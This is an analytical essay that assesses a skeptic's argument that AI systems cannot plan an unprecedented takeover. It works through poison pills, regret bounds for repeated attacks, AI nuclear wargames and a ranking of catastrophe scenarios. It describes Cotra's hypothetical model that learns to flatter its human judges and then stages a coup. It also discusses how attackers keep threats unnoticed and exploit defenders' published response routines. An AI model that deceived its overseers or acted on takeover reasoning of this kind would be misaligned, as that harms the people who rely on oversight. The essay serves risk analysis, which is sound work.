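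Another common version lets every shareholder except the bidder buy cheap new shares in the target. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $10 each, and a bidder buys 20 of them. The pill lets the owners of the other 80 shares buy one new share for $5 for each share they own. If they all do, the company is worth $1,400 and has 180 shares, worth about $7.78 each. The bidder's stake falls from 20 to 11 percent of the company, and its value falls from $200 to about $156. Hardly any bidder would go ahead, so the pill works mainly as a threat.

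Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the poison pill in 1985. *The effect of poison pill adoptions and court rulings on firm entrenchment* (Heron and Lie, 2015) identifies two landmark rulings by the court that year on contests for corporate control. *The Evolution of the Poison Pill* (Anderson, 2026) cites legal scholars who credit the pill with transforming tender offers. Someone who had learned to buy companies from the deals of the 1970s would have had the wrong plan by the late 1980s, because an offer to shareholders could no longer succeed if the target's board refused to remove the pill.

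This history supports the skeptic's claim that opponents can make precedent useless, but doing so took them years. Lipton invented the pill eight years after Inco's bid, and the courts took about three more years to settle that it was legal. ESB's managers could only use an existing defence, bringing in a rival buyer. A planner who moves fast enough may likewise face only defences that already exist.

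The bidders' answer to the pill was also old. They returned to the proxy fight, a decades-old method in which shareholders vote to replace the board, and often combined it with a tender offer. Lipton had designed the pill so that a bidder could still get past it this way. Bidders only needed to see that a familiar method fitted the new situation.

### Learning without a model of the opponent

When a contest repeats, a player can do reasonably well without predicting the opponent at all. A simple method from the theory of online learning keeps a running total of what each option would have earned so far. In each round it chooses at random, favouring the options with higher totals. Regret is the gap between what the player earned and what the best single option would have earned over the same rounds. If each round pays between 0 and 1, the method's expected average regret with K options over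 T rounds is at most

√(ln K / (2T))

This holds however the opponent behaves. For 10 options and 100 rounds, the bound is about 0.11.

For the smuggler's two roads and 100 nights, his expected shortfall against always taking the better road is at most about 0.06 per night, or 6 nights in total. The police watch one road each night, so at least one road must be open on 50 or more nights. He can expect to get through on at least 44, however cleverly the police adapt. If they watch the south road on 90 nights, he can expect to get through on at least 84, while choosing by coin toss would get him through on about 50.

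The bound for a single round with 10 options is about 1.07, which is useless because nobody can lose more than 1. The bound for a single night with the smuggler's two roads is about 0.59, a weaker guarantee than he gets from tossing a coin. A smuggler who goes to prison the first time the police stop him cannot use the method either. If he has an even chance of being stopped each night, his chance of lasting ten nights is about 0.1 percent. The method therefore helps with the parts of a plan that an attacker can repeat safely, such as sending fraudulent e-mails, but not with a final seizure of power.

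The player also has to find out what the other options would have earned. The smuggler can work this out because he knows that the police are always on exactly one road. A player who sees only the result of the chosen option learns much more slowly. A standard bound for that case is √(2K ln K / T), where K is the number of options and T is the number of rounds. With 10 options, the bound is about 0.68 after 100 rounds and takes 4,000 rounds to fall to 0.11.

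A strategy can also have low regret and still fail. If the police buy a second car, the smuggler has no regret, because neither road offers any hope of getting through.

### Unnoticed plans and standard responses

Opponents respond only to what they notice, and the retry formula showed how much a planner gains when failures usually go unnoticed. KataGo often had many moves left to save its ring, but it rated its position as safe. An attacker who can keep opponents unaware of the threat does not have to predict how they would respond if they understood it.

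When people do notice, they often follow a documented routine. A bank that suspects fraud freezes the account. A company that finds an intruder in its network disconnects the affected computers and restores its files from backups. Many organisations publish their emergency plans, so an attacker can read about the likely response as well as the attack.

The skeptic can answer that routines cover the threats people expect. Japan's emperor broke with his routine to stop the 1936 uprising. People who believe they face a takeover have strong reasons to abandon their routines, so the record is probably least reliable for the responses that would matter most.

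### Language models against thinking opponents

An early test of whether AI could handle such opponents used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. According to *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Meta's program Cicero, published in 2022, combined a 2.7-billion-parameter language model with separate planning algorithms and learned from records of human games. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran about two dozen games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed the people through strategy, but it was poor at deception and persuasion. Its success is therefore better evidence of what planning can achieve than of what a language model can achieve by talking.

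More recent language models can reason about an opponent without a separate planner. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, each against another model or a copy of itself. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and forecast the other's next move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which Payne scored as 1,000 on a scale that the models could not see. A return to the starting position scored 0.

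| Model | Forecasts within 50 points | Average error (points) | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 85 | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 97 | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51% | 149 | 8% |

The 50-point margin is generous in places. For example, a forecast of a major conventional attack (80 points) counts as accurate even if the opponent began nuclear signalling (125) instead.

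The forecasts were worst when a deadline changed the opponent's behaviour. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost all four of its games against the other models. With a fixed last turn, it escalated much further and won six of eight. In one of these games, Claude was close to total victory on the second-to-last turn. It noted that GPT-5.2 had not followed through on earlier nuclear threats but that desperation might change this, and forecast a nuclear demonstration (250 points). GPT-5.2 instead threatened a full nuclear strike (850 points) and won.

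Payne also describes two games in which Gemini expected something milder and GPT-5.2 launched an all-out nuclear war. Those examples exaggerate Gemini's forecasting errors, because GPT-5.2 had chosen less extreme actions (725 and 950 points), which a rule simulating accidents raised to 1,000.

GPT-5.2's restraint was the kind of pattern Lucas warned about, because it lasted in open-ended games but broke down in games with deadlines. Claude had enough information about the deadlines to expect this, and it even mentioned the danger, but it still underestimated how much GPT-5.2's behavior would change. This is some evidence for the skeptic's fourth premise, that current systems cannot simulate well enough, although newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Payne notes that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change.

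The same games show that opponents do not always adapt. When Claude used nuclear options, it usually went further than it had announced. Its rivals could see this in the record of its past moves but did not adjust.

A takeover attempt could put its opponents under a deadline too. Officials who had tolerated a series of small intrusions might take drastic action, such as shutting down data centres or cutting a country's network connections, if they believed they had one last chance to stop the takeover. Their earlier tolerance would be poor evidence of what they would do then. The planner could try to hide from them how little time they had, but it would have to predict what would alarm them.

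## Which AI catastrophe scenarios the argument weakens

The skeptic's argument has four premises: a takeover has no precedent, learned habits work only near precedent, success further from precedent requires simulation, and current systems cannot simulate well enough. If all four are true, the argument most weakens scenarios in which the plan has to work the first time, includes unfamiliar steps, depends on the AI system for foresight, and faces opponents who adapt. Few catastrophe scenarios have all of these features.

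| Scenario | Must it work the first time? | Do its steps have precedents? | Who supplies the foresight? | Do opponents adapt? | How much the argument weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned system suddenly takes over | Probably | Many do, but holding power against everyone does not | The system | Yes, if they notice in time | A lot |
| People use AI to seize a state | The open phase must | Yes, in past coups | The plotters | Yes, but fewer people can refuse to help | A little |
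| People direct a capable system that does not plan | Often not | Depends on the operation | The people directing it | Yes | A little |
| Attackers repeat known methods at a larger scale | No | Yes | Mostly whoever devised the methods | Yes, often slowly | Hardly at all |
| People gradually lose influence | No | Most single decisions do | Nobody | Some resist, but competition works against them | A little, and more in its extreme form |
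| Systems without foresight help build systems that have it | No | Yes, in ordinary AI research | Researchers | Little opposition to each step | May delay it |

### A sudden takeover

In Ajeya Cotra's detailed 2022 version of the first scenario, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex on a huge variety of tasks and rewards it largely according to what human judges like. Alex learns that telling the judges what they want to hear sometimes gets more reward than honesty. Magma then puts at least hundreds of thousands of copies of Alex to work on research. Progress becomes so fast that the company's researchers are like people from 1700 watching a sped-up film of the next three centuries. Eventually the copies predict that they will do better by seizing control than by obeying, and they carry out a swift coup.

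Alex needs foresight to judge when a coup would succeed and to carry it out. Cotra assumes that Alex has it by stipulating that training produces a creative planner with a broad understanding of the world. She does give a reason to expect the broad understanding, and it counts against the second premise. She argues that a model that must predict many kinds of text very accurately cannot memorise them all, so it has to learn deeper principles, such as how causes work and how people think, which also apply in new situations.

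It is less clear that such principles would be enough for a coup that Alex has never practised. Cotra points out that nobody can safely train a model in situations where civilization is really vulnerable to it. She uses this to explain why no test can settle whether a model would attempt a takeover, but the skeptic can add that the model also never gets to practise one. Cotra also calls a takeover attempt a consequence of the model generalizing well, but Alex's motives could generalize to a coup even if its competence did not.

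Two details of the story reduce how much Alex has to predict. People who no longer understand what is happening are slow to adapt. Magma also responds to a failed attempt by penalising it and continuing to train Alex, which Cotra expects to teach Alex patience. Alex might therefore survive some early failures. But these details depend on her assumptions that Magma races ahead and takes only basic precautions. She adopts those assumptions to see where they lead, and says she expects slower progress and more specialised models.

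The argument therefore weakens this scenario most, at least for present systems. But Alex is a future system, and the fourth premise may not be true of it, particularly if Byrnes is right that developers will build a new kind of AI that plans.

How much this lowers the overall risk depends on how much of it came from sudden takeover. Someone might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent, with 4 percentage points coming from sudden takeover. If the argument leads them to conclude that sudden takeover is only a quarter as likely as they had thought, the total falls to 7 percent.

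### When people supply the plan

A human plotter can do the predicting himself and use AI only for labour, so the AI does not have to foresee anything and he has fewer people to recruit. The plotter in the earlier example, who needed ten officers, had a 39 percent chance of recruiting them all if one in ten of those who refused reported him. If AI systems can do the work of seven officers, he needs only three, and his chance rises to 75 percent. If half of those who refuse report him, the same change raises his chance from about 2 percent to 30 percent.

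A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey only him. An employee of an AI company might secretly train a model to favour him, then wait for the government to adopt it. A small group might keep the most capable model to itself and use it to find weaknesses in everyone else's security. AI systems cannot yet replace most soldiers, and these plots still require somebody to predict how the remaining people will react. But the plotters can learn from past coups and judge people about as well as earlier plotters could.

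Carlsmith's definition of a dangerous system requires the system itself to plan and to understand the consequences of power, but people can supply the planning and the understanding. Most experts attribute Stuxnet, a computer program that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, to the United States and Israel. After years of preparation, people, not the program, chose the target and decided that the attack was worth the political risk. An intelligence agency could direct a far more capable AI system in the same way, choosing when it acts, when it hides and how it responds to countermeasures.

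Human attention limits how many AI agents a group can direct. If each of 1,000 agents needs one five-minute decision a day, about ten people can direct them all. With 100,000 agents, it would take about 1,000 people, who would find it hard to keep a secret. The group could let the agents make more of their own decisions, but then it would again depend on the foresight that the skeptic says the agents lack.

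Societies already have police, courts and export controls to deal with people who misuse dangerous technology, so a skeptic may call these scenarios ordinary misuse. Those institutions would be more useful here than against a misaligned system acting alone. But they have not stopped the spread of nuclear weapons or cyberweapons, and an AI system is much easier to copy than a warhead and has many more uses. AI that replaced a dictator's soldiers and clerks would also remove one of the main checks on the dictator's power.

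A takeover is no less permanent when people misuse AI to carry it out. The plotters may even make it easier for a misaligned system to seize power, by putting AI in charge of the weapons and removing the people who could have restrained it.

### Known attacks at a larger scale

In May 2017 a program called WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment to unlock them. It spread through a flaw in Windows, using a method that hackers had published in April. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it. The National Health Service in England had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments.

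WannaCry made little money. Few victims paid, and a security researcher halted most of its spread within hours by registering a web address he found in its code. The attackers plainly had not foreseen that, but the damage did not depend on their plan succeeding.

The skeptic's argument is about whether a plan succeeds, so it gives little reason to doubt scenarios in which an attacker can fail and still do great harm. An AI system could repeat known attacks against thousands of targets and keep using the ones that work. If scale changes the causal rules, as when every hospital in a country loses its computers at once, an attacker would need to understand the new rules to govern the country afterwards, but not just to cause harm.

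WannaCry caused serious disruption but not a catastrophe, and repeating its method may not be enough to cause one. The method stops working against defenders who install a fix. Some methods also require skills that are hard to copy, as Aum Shinrikyo found with biological weapons.

### Losing influence without a plot

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control without anyone planning it. They argue that economies and governments serve people largely because they depend on people. Payments for labour have made up about 60 percent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Governments rely on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. If AI systems do most of this work, firms and governments will have less reason to care what people want, and people will have less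 power to insist on it.

A company can replace its accounts department with software because the software is cheaper, without knowing where the economy is heading. Its competitors then have to do the same or charge more. Many such decisions could add up to a gradual loss of control, which *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes as unintentional, with no single agent or defining event behind it.

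Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) has two parts. In the first, machine learning makes society better at getting what it can measure, which may differ from what people want. For example, a system rewarded for reducing reported crime might discourage people from reporting it. In the second, training produces patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence and eventually cause sudden breakdowns. Such patterns could spread without foresight, because the ones that gain influence survive.

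The skeptic's argument is stronger against the second part if a breakdown leaves AI systems in control, because they might have to coordinate against people who resist. But if AI systems already ran the factories and armies by then, they would need a much less elaborate plan than Cotra's Alex would.

The premises also count against the most extreme version of gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to become more competitive than people in almost every role, including decision-making. If AI systems fail in situations far from precedent, people will still have to handle a new kind of banking crisis or an unfamiliar disease, and those who do will keep some influence. They might be a small group, though, because most work has plenty of precedent. Most people could still lose their economic and political leverage.

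Slow change should also leave time to correct course. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If that progress stalls or people stop it, the process might end partway.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that people may notice the problem and still fail to coordinate. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profits to influence politicians and public opinion. A government could tax those companies and support the people who lose their jobs, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. A country that limits AI to protect its citizens' influence may fall behind countries that do not. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

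Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence governments and culture as an example of economic power spreading into politics. The same history partly supports the skeptic. About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965 and about 12 percent did in 2022, so people did correct course, although it took decades. They did it through governments, courts and medical institutions that still depended on people, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that dependence to change.

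Christiano also doubts that a slow change would stay reversible. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he imagined that people had delegated their work to 100 billion AI workers. He said people would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers could stop anyone who tried to undo the change. People might therefore lose the chance to correct course while everything still seemed to be going well. But this is a prediction about a future society, and so far the gradual scenarios rest much more on reasoning about incentives than on measured losses of human influence.

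### Helping to build a planner

An AI system that cannot plan a takeover can still help people build one that can. AI research suits trial and error, because researchers can measure their results and a failed experiment usually wastes only time and computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. However, small experiments do not always predict what will work in large models, because some improvements help large models more than small ones.

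The AI companies' own figures show that their use of AI for this work is growing rapidly. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic's statement that Claude writes 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before the preview release of its coding tool. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to a company chart that Willison describes, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of AI cost almost nothing in February 2026 and roughly $600 by late August.

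These figures measure activity, and eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much progress. In surveys that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold gain with Claude Mythos Preview. Both figures are self-reported. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) starts from the common observation that AI agents contribute to frontier research but pick only the low-hanging fruit.

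Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI's contribution to its own improvement would make progress keep accelerating even if companies added no more researchers or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their basic model it happens when

a + b × c > 1

Each letter is a percentage change caused by a 1 percent increase in something else:

- a is the change in the rate of new algorithmic improvements when algorithms become more efficient, leaving aside the help of better AI. It is usually below 1, because ideas become harder to find.
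- b is the change in that rate when AI becomes more capable.
- c is the change in AI capability when algorithms become more efficient.

If a is 0.4 and b × c is 0.5 (both invented values), a + b × c is 0.9 and growth gradually slows. If b × c rises to 0.7, the sum is 1.1 and growth accelerates.

To apply the model, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They calculate that the feedback would sustain itself only if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is about 9 percent. But they think the feedback has been getting stronger, and they do not rule out reaching the threshold soon. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of them wrote that shortages of data, computing power or experiments might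 stop an acceleration, but that the evidence for any of these limits was not overwhelming.

Crossing the threshold might not be obvious at the time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a similar model, in which each improvement leads to further ones in later generations. If each gain produces another half as large, an initial gain of 10 points eventually leads to a total of 20. If each gain produces a larger one, the first few may still look like ordinary progress.

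Building a planner does not require crossing that threshold. Companies are adding researchers and chips every year, and AI only has to make the researchers' work somewhat faster. The researchers can still set the direction and judge the results. If full automation follows, people may have less control over what it produces. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that monitoring AI systems and shaping their behaviour would matter much more if those systems could build their own successors.

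The skeptic can best respond here by using Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad capabilities. AI systems might become much better at improving AI algorithms without becoming much better at other work. Automated research could therefore produce systems that plan extremely well when working on software but still misjudge the people trying to stop them.
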